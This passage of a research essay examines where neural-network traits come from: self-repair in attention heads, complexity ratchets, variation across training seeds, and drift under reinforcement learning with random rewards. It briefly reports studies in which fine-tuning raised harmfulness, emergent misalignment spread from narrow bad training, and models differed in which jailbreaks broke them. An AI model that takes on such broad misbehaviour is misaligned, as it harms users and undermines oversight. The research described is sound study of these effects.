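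Rushing and Nanda also found that the backup heads in GPT-2 copy names on other text, where nothing has failed. When they gave these heads the input that the main heads usually receive, the backups started copying names in the test sentences too. One explanation is that several heads can do the job, and each does it only if an earlier head has not. Training could then have selected each head for its ordinary work, with the backup behaviour as a by-product. This would be excess capacity in the biological sense, like CYT-18's binding to the intron. However, Rushing and Nanda noted that heads for some basic tasks, such as attending to the previous word, did not seem to have backups.

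Other apparent backups are not spare parts at all. Suppose one component adds 1 to a word's score and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7. Deleting the first removes both effects, so the score falls by only 0.3, and the later component seems to have come to the rescue. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this explains self-repair in general. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried slightly more than half of the verdict. They then weakened the signal in these neurons by degrees until it was reversed. If λ is the strength of the signal, with 1 for normal and −1 for reversed, the contribution E of a later component followed

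E(λ) = c + γλ

where c and γ are constants for that component and type of statement. A dormant backup should do nothing until the signal drops below some level and then switch on. A straight line means that the component was responding to the signal all along. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. For 52 of them the slope was negative, so they pulled against the main neurons in the undamaged model and relaxed as the signal weakened. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the contributions at strengths in between fairly well.

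Ahmad and colleagues chose components connected with words like "true" and "wrong", so these numbers don't show how common such counterweights are. In GPT-2's name-copying task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the straight line, all of them counterweights, so there may still be some dormant backups. They consider it an open question why models have this capacity. This kind of opposition could make a model less overconfident, and if it does, training may have selected for it.

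### Would the protected parts decay?

Excess capacity can start a ratchet, but the part it protects must then deteriorate before the protection becomes necessary. Frank (2023), in *Robustness and complexity*, calls this the paradox of robustness and illustrates it with computer storage. Once storage arrays spread partly redundant copies of data over many disks, engineers no longer needed reliable disks and bought cheaper ones that failed more often. The arrays then depended on the redundancy. Frank links this process to the dense wiring of deep neural networks, but only as an analogy.

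This could plausibly happen during training. In the example where a later component subtracts 0.7, strengthening the first component by 10% raises the final score by 0.03 instead of 0.1. The gradient that maintains the first component is therefore less than a third as strong as it would be without the later one, and weight decay could shrink the first component further. But none of these self-repair studies followed the main components through training to see whether they weakened as the compensation grew.

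Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, followed a related pattern through training. They compared the directions of what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream, on a scale from 1 (same direction) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (opposite). In five of seven families of language models, neighbouring layers scored about −0.2 on average, so each layer partly cancelled what the previous one added. When the team changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction to match. In OLMo 7B, the pattern was absent after 5% of training, had appeared by 21%, and then strengthened and spread to more layers despite weight decay.

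This is the nearest thing to a growing, unnecessary dependency in a large language model. It resembles the identity task, where noise made one layer stretch signals and another undo the stretching. The correction may be useful, though it looks wasteful because only one layer can use the information before the next erases it. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that each layer adds possible interpretations and the next removes those that don't fit. In one model, corrections were most frequent on numbers, dates and punctuation, whose meaning depends on context, and less frequent on words like "sustainability". GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models lack the pattern, so language models can work without it, though those two also differ from the others in design. A better test would be to train two otherwise identical models, penalise opposition between neighbouring layers in one, and see whether its loss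 is higher.

### Units that stop learning

Mathematicians have proved that one change in networks can be irreversible, but that change removes structure. In *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025) studied loss of plasticity, in which a network trained for a long time learns new tasks less well than a fresh one. They cite Dohare and colleagues (2024), among others, for evidence that standard networks lose plasticity sharply over long sequences of tasks.

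The simplest cause is a dead unit. Suppose a ReLU unit receives an input x between 0 and 1 and computes ReLU(x − 2). Since x − 2 is always negative, the output is always zero, and a small change to the unit's weights doesn't affect it. The gradient for these weights is therefore zero on every example. The unit can become active only if changes elsewhere in the network, or new data, give it inputs above 2.

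Duplicate units form another trap, which occurs under more conditions than Chen and colleagues described. Joudaki and colleagues proved that it also holds under Adam, and that the duplicates' weights don't have to be equal as long as certain sums of their incoming and outgoing weights match. To test this, they widened a trained network by copying its units and then kept training it. Under SGD, the copies never separated.

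While two units remain identical, neither can lose an ability that the other keeps, so the network can't gain a component the way the fungal proton pump did. But identical units separate easily. In simple networks, adding noise 1% as large as the gradient for a single step was enough to make the copies begin to separate, and dropout separated them too. Weight decay can also break some of the symmetries. Networks that start from random weights rarely contain exact duplicates at first, though training can bring units close to that state.

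Pruning removes structure more directly. Developers delete weights or units that contribute little, usually so that the model takes less compute to run. This would stop a ratchet if it removed spare parts before the network came to depend on them, but developers often prune only after training. Pruning still provides indirect evidence. A ratchet that had run for long should leave few parts that a network can lose, yet Rushing and Nanda cite work by Michel and colleagues in which models lost individual attention heads without much harm.

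### Ratchets in simulated evolution

No published experiment seems to have shown a complexity ratchet in a network trained by gradient descent. The clearest examples come from computer simulations of evolution. In *The complexity ratchet*, Liard, Parsons and colleagues (2020) evolved digital organisms to match a triangular curve, which a single gene could do. They ran 300 populations for 270,000 generations each. Most became complex and almost never became simple again, although complex organisms were much less fit than simple ones. When the team removed selection, the organisms quickly lost their complexity. Raising the mutation rate also often made them simpler.

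In Liard and colleagues' explanation, which does not rely on drift, mutations that lead to the simple solution are beneficial early in a run. Once an organism has taken a different route, the same mutations become harmful, and only further additions improve its fitness. Gradient descent could plausibly produce complexity the same way, since it also makes whatever small improvement is available from the current weights. The irregular patchwork behind Kumar and colleagues' SGD skull could have arisen this way. If so, training selected for each step, and the needless complexity of the whole was a by-product.

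Complexity can rise without a ratchet. Adding a harmless part to a working solution produces another working solution, so complex solutions may outnumber simple ones. If so, a system that moves among them at random will usually become more complex. *Neutrally Evolving Interlocking Complexity in the Quandary Den* (Walsh, 2026) separated this effect from a ratchet using a game in which each gene controls one member of a team. The program added and removed genes with equal probability and rejected any change that lowered the team's score. Walsh also generated teams at random to estimate how many successful ones existed at each size.

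Evolved teams were larger than this estimate predicted only when members could hit each other, all members started from the same place, and new genes began as copies of old ones. An extra member sometimes ended the game sooner, so its teammates never reached their later moves. Mutations could turn these unused moves into attacks on the team without lowering the score. Removing the extra member would then prolong the game, and its teammates would carry out the attacks. In most other conditions, the number of members a team needed also tended to rise, but each contributed less, much like the parallel weights that share one job.

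Neural networks that perform a task equally well can also differ significantly in computational complexity. *Information Fragmentation, Encryption and Information Flow in Complex Biological Networks* (2021) reports such differences among networks that all perform a task perfectly, and discusses a neutral ratchet as one possible cause.

### An experiment on trained networks

A similar test for gradient descent could start with a task whose smallest exact solution is known, such as returning the input. The experimenters would place that solution inside a wider network and give each spare neuron random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero. The spare neurons would not affect the output at first, but gradient descent could still change their weights. Training would then continue long after the loss flattened.

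At regular intervals, the experimenters would copy the network and delete each neuron in turn, then each pair, because a neuron can seem unimportant when another can take over its role. They would count the neurons whose deletion raised the error above a fixed limit. If there is a ratchet, this count should keep rising while the training loss stays the same. Runs without weight decay, without batch noise and with equal noise in every weight would show whether optimiser bias or drift caused the rise.

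Following Walsh, they would also compare the trained networks with a random sample of equally good networks of the same size, to rule out random wandering. They would test whether a new dependency was locked in by slowly shrinking a neuron that had become necessary while the rest of the network continued to train. If the loss stayed flat, as it would for the two parallel weights, the network could have lost the dependency at any time. If the loss had to rise first on every route they tried, that would be good evidence of a ratchet.

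The experimenters would also need to record the network's outputs on inputs unlike those in training. A ratchet could add many interdependent parts that together compute exactly what the original network did. These parts would affect the model's dispositions only if they changed what the network does in new circumstances.

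## How differently do models behave when trained on the same objective?

Researchers can train models with the same recipe but different random seeds to see how much their behaviour in new circumstances varies. A new seed usually changes the starting weights and the order of the examples, but not the data, the loss function or the other settings. If two runs reach the same loss but only one model acquires a trait, the loss function did not determine whether a model would have that trait.

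Agreement between runs is harder to interpret. Training may have selected for a trait that appears in every run, but the trait could also be a by-product or come from an optimiser bias that the runs share. If the runs all started from one pretrained model, they may have inherited the trait from it.

Even when models trained on the same objective behave differently, selection may still have shaped each model's behavior. Suppose two rules of thumb work equally well on the training data. Training would strengthen either one because it lowers the loss, and chance would determine only which one a given run adopts.

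### A hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early Google language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in the order of their training examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT. Every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on a standard test whose examples resembled those in training.

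The team then used sentence pairs in which shared words are misleading. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, with an average of 19%. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many low points that attract the network equally, so small chance differences determine where it ends up.

All 100 runs made some of the same mistakes. Given the sentence "The student was stopped by the doctor," the models concluded that the student had stopped the doctor. No run got more than 4% of such sentences right. Nobody intended the models to assume that shared words signal implication, but the assumption works well on the training data, so training probably selected for it.

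D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on new data from the same source. They contrast this with cases where the training data contains a misleading pattern. For example, one skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Because the ink predicted cancer in the training images, one would expect every run to produce a model that uses it, whereas underspecified traits should vary between runs.

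D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. Their average accuracy on ordinary photographs was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease also varied more on images from a type of camera absent from training.

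In another experiment, the team pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. They then measured how closely each model's associations between occupations and gender followed US employment statistics. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, although scores on the task itself ranged only from 0.87 to 0.90. The training did not determine how strong the association would be, but the association appeared in every run, which suggests that it came from the text.

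Test scores can overstate the variation between seeds, because a test has a limited number of questions and some runs happen to do well on them. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT. For the smaller size, the standard deviation of error rates was 0.80 points, but an estimated 0.21 points after correcting for this effect. For the larger size, it was 2.24 points before the correction and 2.08 after, so most of the variation reflected real differences between runs.

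### Repeated runs of language models

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, extended the Pythia family to ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Most runs went through the same phases at about the same time and reached similar accuracy. Their answers to individual questions agreed much less. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they settled at around 0.5. Two of the largest models had sudden jumps in their loss during training and ended up less accurate, so they are evidence of training going wrong rather than of equally good solutions.

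Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, used the same models to study when abilities appear. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. At the smaller sizes, some runs never learned to do this. At 160 million and 410 million weights, all ten runs learned it suddenly, but at different points in training. Chance affected only the timing in these larger models, so someone comparing the runs halfway through might have mistaken a delay for a lasting difference.

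Fewer studies have repeated training to see how much values or harmful behaviour vary. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) reports an experiment that trained three language models on various mixes of political preferences, with three seeds for each of five training methods. The models' agreement with Democratic preferences varied little between seeds, with a typical standard deviation of 0.012 to 0.076 depending on the model and method. All runs of a model began from the same pretrained weights, so the experiment did not measure how much a new pretraining run would change the results.

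In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave 150 small models the same safety training. They found that the pretraining data strongly influenced how often a model refused harmful requests, but which ones it refused depended far more on the pretraining run than on the data.

Fine-tuning can also make a model less safe. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), harmfulness rose substantially in every run, but by different amounts. In the most extreme case, the same training recipe produced harmfulness scores of 0.73 and 0.82 with two different random seeds. That case used Dolly, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers that does not reward harmful replies, so the loss of safety looks more like a by-product than something training selected for.

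Models trained the same way can behave alike in one respect and differently in another. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three runs that fine-tuned a model with 35 billion weights to reason in Greek. The three resulting models always reasoned in Greek, and at similar length, but the share of replies that lacked the requested answer line ranged from 3% to 41%.

Researchers have also looked for variation in emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely. If the training data don't determine whether the wider misbehaviour appears, some runs should fit the data equally well without it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several learning schedules in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* and found no run that was clearly better aligned at a similar or lower training loss. This fits the view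 that the wider misbehaviour is a by-product of learning the narrow task, though other schedules or seeds might have avoided it. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that seemingly minor properties of the training examples strongly affected whether the misbehaviour appeared. Repeating a run with new seeds but identical examples could therefore make the effect look more general than it is.

### Do the same parts recur?

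Networks that behave alike may still differ inside. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) used 100 million word fragments to test whether neurons in five separately trained copies of GPT-2 were active on the same inputs. A neuron counted as universal if its correlation with its best matches in the other copies exceeded a random baseline by more than 0.5. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (1.3%) in the medium-sized model passed, and about 4% of those in the small one. Universal neurons usually had clear meanings. One responded to medical text, and another to a comma just before the current word.

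Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed the small models through training. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.7% at the one-quarter point to 5.7% at the three-quarter point, and over 80% of those found at one stage were still universal at the next.

The other 95% or more are not necessarily accidents, because two networks can represent the same information along different directions. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream of one Pythia run and found that it failed completely on another. After the second run's activity was rotated to line up with the first's, the autoencoder worked almost as well as it had on the original run. Much of the apparent difference between the runs therefore came from their using different coordinates.

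Sparse autoencoders also vary from run to run. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained several on the same layer of the same language model, and only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. The figure depends heavily on the size of the autoencoder and the rule for matching features. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the share of features that matched fell from 92% in autoencoders with 512 features to 55% in those with 32,768. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) used a strict matching rule and found that fewer than 4% matched. A comparison between two models therefore needs, as a baseline, a second autoencoder trained on the same model.

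Experiments that intervene on a network avoid this problem. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how ten training runs of the 160-million-weight Pythia model work out who received something, as in "John gave the drink to Mary". They ran the model on two prompts with different answers, then replaced the outputs of some attention heads on one prompt with their outputs on the other. If the model switched to the other prompt's answer more than 90% of the time, those heads counted as enough to carry the answer. All ten runs were between 91% and 99% accurate on the task. One head was enough in two runs, two heads in four runs and three heads in three runs. In the remaining run, the smallest set they found had five heads.

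The arrangement also changed within a run. In the run that He and colleagues followed most closely, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 onwards. Over that time, the share of prompts on which the best single head was enough to produce the answer fell from a peak of 93% to 29%. The smallest sufficient set of heads changed size twelve times between checkpoints, ranging from one head to five.

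This may not be movement along a flat direction, although it resembles it. Accuracy on one task can stay constant while the loss on all other text keeps falling, and training may have changed which heads perform the task because that reduced the loss on other text. The set of heads shrank as well as grew, so this also doesn't look like a ratchet that only adds heads.

### Complex differences or a choice between strategies?

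BERT models seem to vary on sentence pairs largely because they learn one of two strategies. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues found that McCoy and colleagues' 100 models fell into two separate valleys of the loss. Models in one valley made some use of syntax, while those in the other mostly relied on which words the sentences shared.

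Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found an even clearer split in small networks that learned to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" A network could learn to move the main clause's auxiliary verb, which is the rule in English, or the first auxiliary in the sentence. The training questions fitted both rules. But for "The dog that can bark will run", the first rule produces "Will the dog that can bark run?" and the second produces "Can the dog that bark will run?"

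The team trained 80 networks for each mixture of data. When 90% of the other sentences in the mixture favoured the English rule, most six-layer networks applied it every time, but some never did. Three-layer networks mostly scored around 70%, apparently because they were too small to learn either rule consistently.

Some splits of this kind are between better and worse solutions. Zhao and colleagues also did 80 training runs in which they reset the last layers of a language model with half a billion weights, then trained it on news mixed with multiple-choice questions. In some runs the model learned to answer in the right format, while in others it scored close to zero. The two groups were visible in the loss on multiple-choice questions but not in the overall training loss. Training on these questions favoured learning the format, so the low-scoring models had probably just failed to learn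 it.

Each grammatical rule in these cases is fairly complex, but training built it because it lowered the loss, and the seed only determined which of the two rules prevailed. Chance could produce more variety if a model's behaviour depended on many such choices. Twenty independent choices between two options give about a million combinations, so every model could have its own profile. But, as with Arthur's 23-letter phrase, chance alone would be very unlikely to produce one particular combination, and even less likely to produce it in several runs.

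### Tests for the origin of a trait

Suppose again that reinforcement learning on arithmetic makes a chatbot more formal. Five tests can help distinguish the four possible origins of this change. The table shows the expected result of each test for each origin.

| Test | Selected for | By-product | Optimiser bias | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat with new seeds | More formal in most runs | More formal in most runs | More formal in most runs | More formal in some runs, less in others |
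| Stop the reward from depending on tone | Effect disappears | Effect remains | Effect remains | Direction still varies |
| Give random rewards | Effect disappears | Effect disappears | Effect may remain | Direction still varies |
| Score the same answers in both tones | Formal versions score higher | No difference | No difference | No difference |
| Track formality across checkpoints | Rises while formal answers earn more | Rises with the rewarded trait | Rises steadily, even when reward is flat | Wanders |

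Repeating training with new random seeds can help test whether a trait arose by drift. Under drift, a model is as likely to become less formal as more formal, so ten increases in ten runs would happen about once in a thousand tries. Smaller samples are weak evidence. A trait that appears in 55% of runs still has a 5% chance of appearing in all of five runs. Even consistent results can't distinguish selection from by-products or optimiser bias. The experimenters should also change the starting weights and the data order separately, because only the data order involves drift in the strict sense. If every run starts from the same pretrained model, they would need to repeat pretraining to find out whether that model's quirks caused the trait.

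To test whether the reward favoured a formal tone, the experimenters could have a program rewrite every answer in the same plain style before grading it. If the chatbot no longer becomes formal, training had selected for the tone. If it still does, they could stop rewarding step-by-step working to see whether the tone was a by-product of that. Each version needs several runs with different seeds. For the Greek reasoning model, the researchers estimated needing about 11 runs of each version to detect a difference of 6.3 percentage points and about 40 to detect one of 3.2. A negative result is also ambiguous if some other part of the reward favours formality.

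When random numbers replace the rewards, no behaviour earns more than another on average, so neither selection nor its by-products can push the model in a consistent direction. A change that recurs across seeds then points to optimiser bias, as in experiments that trained language models to do mathematics with random rewards. However, random rewards also alter the size and pattern of the updates, so they may exaggerate a bias or hide one that depends on the real reward.

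An audit of the reward has to score the same answers in both formal and informal tones, because formal answers may score higher on average only because they contain better arithmetic. This takes much less compute than retraining, and a similar audit helped explain why one company's models kept mentioning goblins. But it shows only that the reward could have strengthened the trait. The effect might have been too weak to matter, or the model might have produced too few formal answers early in training for the reward to reinforce them. The audit also has to use the grader from the stage of training when the trait appeared.

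Checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, show whether the formality was there before reinforcement learning began. They also help separate optimiser bias from random drift. Change from a constant bias grows in proportion to the number of training steps, while change from drift typically grows with the square root of that number. A hundred times as many steps would therefore produce about a hundred times the change under bias but only about ten times under drift. In practice, changing learning rates can blur this difference. Timing alone is weak evidence of cause because many traits change at once. A trait that grows while the measured reward is flat may also be improving something the experimenters did not measure.

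## Can reinforcement learning strengthen behaviour that earns no extra reward?

A model can drift only in ways that training doesn't correct, and reinforcement learning leaves more of these than prediction does. Suppose a model can finish a sum with "The answer is 12" or "So we get 12". If 70% of comparable pretraining texts use the first wording, pretraining loss is lowest when the model gives it a 70% probability, so pretraining corrects any departure from that. In reinforcement learning, a program that checks only the number gives both endings the same reward, so the reward doesn't correct a shift from one to the other.

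Reinforcement learning also has a different kind of noise. SGD's noise has no component along directions in weight space that leave the model's outputs unchanged. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from responses it sampled itself, and each update changes the probability of whatever it happened to write. Some training recipes limit this by penalising the model for moving away from its starting point, but others omit the penalty.

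### Two actions with equal rewards

The simplest case is a model that chooses between two actions, both of which always earn a reward of 1. It picks action 1 with probability p, which depends on the gap g between two adjustable scores:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−g))

The basic rule of reinforcement learning raises the log-probability of the chosen action in proportion to its reward. With a step size of η, the gap changes by

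+2η(1 − p) with probability p

−2ηp with probability 1 − p

The average change in the gap is 2ηp(1 − p) − 2ηp(1 − p) = 0, and the variance is 4η²p(1 − p). Neither action has an advantage, but the gap still changes randomly. If p starts at one half and η is 0.1, the first step moves the gap by 0.1 in either direction. After 100 steps the gap is typically close to 1 in size, so the model picks one action about 73% of the time.

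The wandering slows as the model approaches certainty. At p = 0.99, 99 steps out of 100 raise the gap by only 0.002, and the other lowers it by about 0.2. The model therefore stays nearly certain for a long time about an action that it came to favour by chance.

Genetic drift resembles the model's drift when p is near ½, but not when p is near 0 or 1. In a population with N copies of a gene, the frequency p of a neutral variant changes each generation with variance p(1 − p)/N. For the model, the variance of the change in p is roughly 4η²p³(1 − p)³. With η = 0.1, the model at p = ½ drifts as fast as a population with 400 gene copies, but at p = 0.99 its variance is more than 600 times smaller than that population's. A population can also lose a variant completely, and then only a new mutation can restore it. The model always keeps some probability of taking the neglected action, though it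 may be too small for the action to appear again in training.

Subtracting the average reward removes this drift. Both actions earn 1 and the average is 1, so the difference is zero and the weights don't change. GRPO subtracts the average within each group of responses.

But the drift returns if rewards vary for some other reason. Suppose the two actions are the two endings, and the reward depends on whether the sum is right. An ending that happens to follow more correct sums in one batch then becomes more likely, like the greeting before a correct answer. If the scores have a variance of 1, each response again contributes a variance of 4η²p(1 − p). Averaging over a group of G responses divides this by about G, so a larger group reduces the drift, as a larger population does. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) derived the exact factor for coin-flip rewards, (1 − 2^(1−G))/G, in *Probe with Participation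 Trophies*. With this factor, the variance is 1.76 times as large for groups of four as for groups of eight.

GRPO also subtracts one average for the whole prompt, not a separate one for each point in the response. Once the model has done a sum correctly, anything it writes afterwards receives the same positive score. Those later words are like the actions in the two-action example when no average is subtracted.

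Chance matters less when a behaviour has even a slight effect on reward. Suppose responses with the first ending are correct more often by a small fraction d, and that both endings and both outcomes are about equally common. After t sampled responses, the average push from the reward is d√t times the typical random movement. Chance therefore dominates while

d < 1/√t

This resembles Kimura's condition for genetic drift, with √t in place of the population size. An advantage of one percentage point matches the noise after about 10,000 responses. In a run of half a million responses, an advantage of 0.14 percentage points would be enough. So in large runs, only behaviours that hardly affect the reward or rarely appear are left to drift.

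### Rewards from a coin flip

When rewards are random, no behaviour earns extra reward on average. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's mathematics model, using GRPO with a coin flip in place of the program that checks answers. The model initially solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a standard set of 500 mathematics problems. Random rewards raised that score by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for rewarding correct answers and 24.1 for rewarding particular wrong answers.

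Accuracy also rose when each response had a 70%, 30% or 0.1% chance of a reward instead of 50%, though at different speeds. When no response ever earned a reward, the model did not change. Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo2 models, however, gained little from random rewards or got worse.

Much of Qwen's gain came from writing code more often. Before this training, it already wrote Python in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and made up the output. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. Under random rewards, the share of answers with code rose to as much as 95.6%. If answers with and without code had each stayed as accurate as before, this shift would have added about ten percentage points, roughly half the gain.

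Shao and colleagues also changed Qwen's coding habit directly. Making Qwen begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points without any training. The same opening reduced the accuracy of one Llama model from 36.8% to 15.2%. When the team rewarded Qwen for putting its answer in a box, accuracy rose, but the gain disappeared when they rewarded only boxed answers that avoided Python. These experiments are good evidence that code helped Qwen, but they do not explain why random rewards made code more common rather than less.

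### Does clipping explain the gains?

Shao and colleagues attribute the rise to clipping, which caps how far one update can change a response's probability. At the usual setting, an update stops encouraging a word once its probability has risen by a fifth, and stops discouraging it once the probability has fallen by a fifth. A word with a probability of 1% reaches the upper limit at 1.2%. A word at 90% can never reach the upper limit, which would be 108%, but updates still stop discouraging it at 72%. Positive and negative scores then no longer cancel, and words that were already likely tend to gain. If this explanation is right, the rise is a clear case of optimiser bias.

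In the team's first comparison, code became more common only with clipping. But when they repeated the unclipped runs with other seeds, accuracy rose in some and fell in others.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, trained the same model several times and came to a different conclusion. Their runs without clipping often improved, while some with clipping got worse. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of the words, and they estimated that the ordinary training signal was at least 17 times as large as clipping's correction to it. Clipping made the model's responses less varied, and they became more varied without it, but accuracy could rise either way. Clipping therefore seems to bias what a model writes, but it probably isn't the main reason for the higher scores.

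### Memory, measurement and model strength

Qwen2.5-Math-7B may have been trained on questions from the MATH-500 test. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave it the first 60% of each question. It completed 54.6% of the questions word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. A Llama model scored 3.8% and 2.4%. On a test published after Qwen's release, Qwen completed none of the questions exactly and answered 2% correctly.

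The team then generated new arithmetic problems that could not have been in the training data. Rewards for correct answers steadily improved Qwen's accuracy on these problems, but random rewards produced no reliable gain. Shao and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Random rewards raised accuracy on a 2024 mathematics contest by 10.2 points. On the 2025 contest, held after the models' training data cutoff, rewards other than those for correct answers changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

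Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for the cause inside the network. According to Mao and colleagues, Yan and Li's team concluded that the middle layers retrieve memorised answers and later layers adapt to the retrieved answers. On this view, random rewards make the model more likely to recall an answer than to work it out.

Part of the gain may also come from a low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen scored much higher before training when they left out the standard chat formatting around each question. Random-reward training largely brought the model up to the score it could already reach without that formatting. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, criticising research of this kind, argued that a model trained to reason better should at least beat the original model prompted with a few worked examples.

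Chen and colleagues doubt that memorised questions fully explain the gains under random rewards, because a stronger model derived from Llama also improved, while a smaller Qwen model that may have seen the test, MATH-500, did not improve as much. But the models used to make the stronger one also showed signs of having seen MATH-500, so this comparison doesn't rule out memorisation.

They propose that a model's strength on the training problems matters. Suppose c of the G responses to a question are correct. Random rewards will miss some of these and reward some wrong ones. Compared with true rewards, the expected loss of encouragement for correct responses is

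c(G − c)/G

With 16 responses, the loss is 4 if 8 are correct and 1.75 if 14 are. Random rewards therefore do less harm to a model that is usually right, and its scores fluctuate less.

This argument explains the greater stability of strong models under random rewards better than it explains their improvement. The encouragement that true rewards would have given is also c(G − c)/G, so the expected loss cancels it exactly. Random rewards therefore give correct answers no net encouragement on average, whatever the model's accuracy. The formula also gives a loss of 1.75 when only 2 of 16 responses are correct.

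### The same responses and the same coin flips

Mao and colleagues tested whether response quality could explain which models benefit. They used two checkpoints of OLMo-2, one from the end of pretraining and one from slightly later, after the model had begun training on a more selective mixture that included mathematics. Each checkpoint wrote responses to newly generated arithmetic problems, and the team assigned rewards by coin flip. They then trained both checkpoints on the same responses and rewards, with 16 paired runs for each set of responses and no clipping.

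| Source of responses | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy before | Mean gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

When both checkpoints were trained on the later one's responses, the later checkpoint gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. Since the responses were the same, the size of the gain must also depend on the checkpoint being trained.

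When the later checkpoint trained on its own responses, its final accuracy varied widely across the 16 runs, from 10.5% to 57.0%. The median was 19.0%, a gain of only 5.5 points, and six runs account for most of the mean gain. The later checkpoint gained more than the earlier one in 11 of the 16 pairs, which could easily happen by chance. The difference between the means is better supported, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 19.0 points.

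Changing the scoring rule also reversed which checkpoint scored higher before training. The models often answered a question and then invented another, and the scoring program sometimes picked up a number from the invented one. When the team ignored everything after the invented question began, the earlier checkpoint started at 41.5% and the later one at 14.5%. Under this rule, training on the later checkpoint's responses lowered the earlier checkpoint's accuracy to 21.2% and raised the later one's to 39.3%. The random rewards changed how the models presented their answers and may also have changed how well they calculated.

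The best result can be misleading, as a larger set of runs shows. The team applied random rewards to 12 checkpoints from this later stage of training, with eight seeds each. The best run ended at 89.5% accuracy, and 15 of the 96 ended at 50% or more. But average accuracy across all 96 runs rose only from 18.5% to 22.2%, and the mean change for a checkpoint ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points. True rewards raised nearly all runs from the same checkpoints above 95%.

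Keeping only the best of eight seeds is a form of selection. The coin flips contain no information about which answers are correct, but an experimenter who picks the most accurate run uses that information. If a developer did the same before release, selection could favour a trait that first appeared by drift.

### Training on nonsense

Mao and colleagues also replaced the arithmetic questions with strings of random word fragments. They kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning in one version, and made the whole prompt random in the other. They trained the last of the 12 checkpoints on each version with 32 seeds, then tested it on real arithmetic problems, where its accuracy before this training was 20.5%.

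With the instruction, the best run reached 68.5%, but the mean fell to 17.5%. Four runs gained more than ten points, and eight ended at 5% or below. Without the instruction, every score recorded during training was between 14.5% and 23%. The two versions also used slightly different random fragments, so the instruction may not explain the whole difference.

This looks much more like drift than a steady push towards better arithmetic. Keeping the instruction made accuracy change more, with half of the runs moving over ten points up or down, but did not raise the average. This is probably because the instruction led the model to write something like a solution, so the random updates affected the weights it uses for arithmetic. Without the instruction, the updates changed the weights by a similar amount, but mostly in ways that did not affect the test.

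The effect of group size was less consistent. In one set of experiments, 5 of 15 runs with groups of four gained more than ten points, compared with none of 15 with groups of eight, as one would expect if smaller groups drift more. But in an earlier sweep of 1,224 runs, the shares gaining that much were almost equal, at 11.4% and 10.9%.

Random rewards can change average behaviour even though Mao and colleagues proved that the average gradient under them is zero. A behaviour usually depends nonlinearly on the weights, so equal steps in opposite directions have unequal effects. In the two-action example, the average gap stays the same, but a model at p = 0.9 becomes slightly less likely on average to choose action 1, because a step down changes p more than an equal step up. As in the identity task, noise and finite steps together produce a small systematic shift, so the change is not purely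 drift. The Adam optimiser also rescales the updates, so its steps need not average to zero even when the gradients do.

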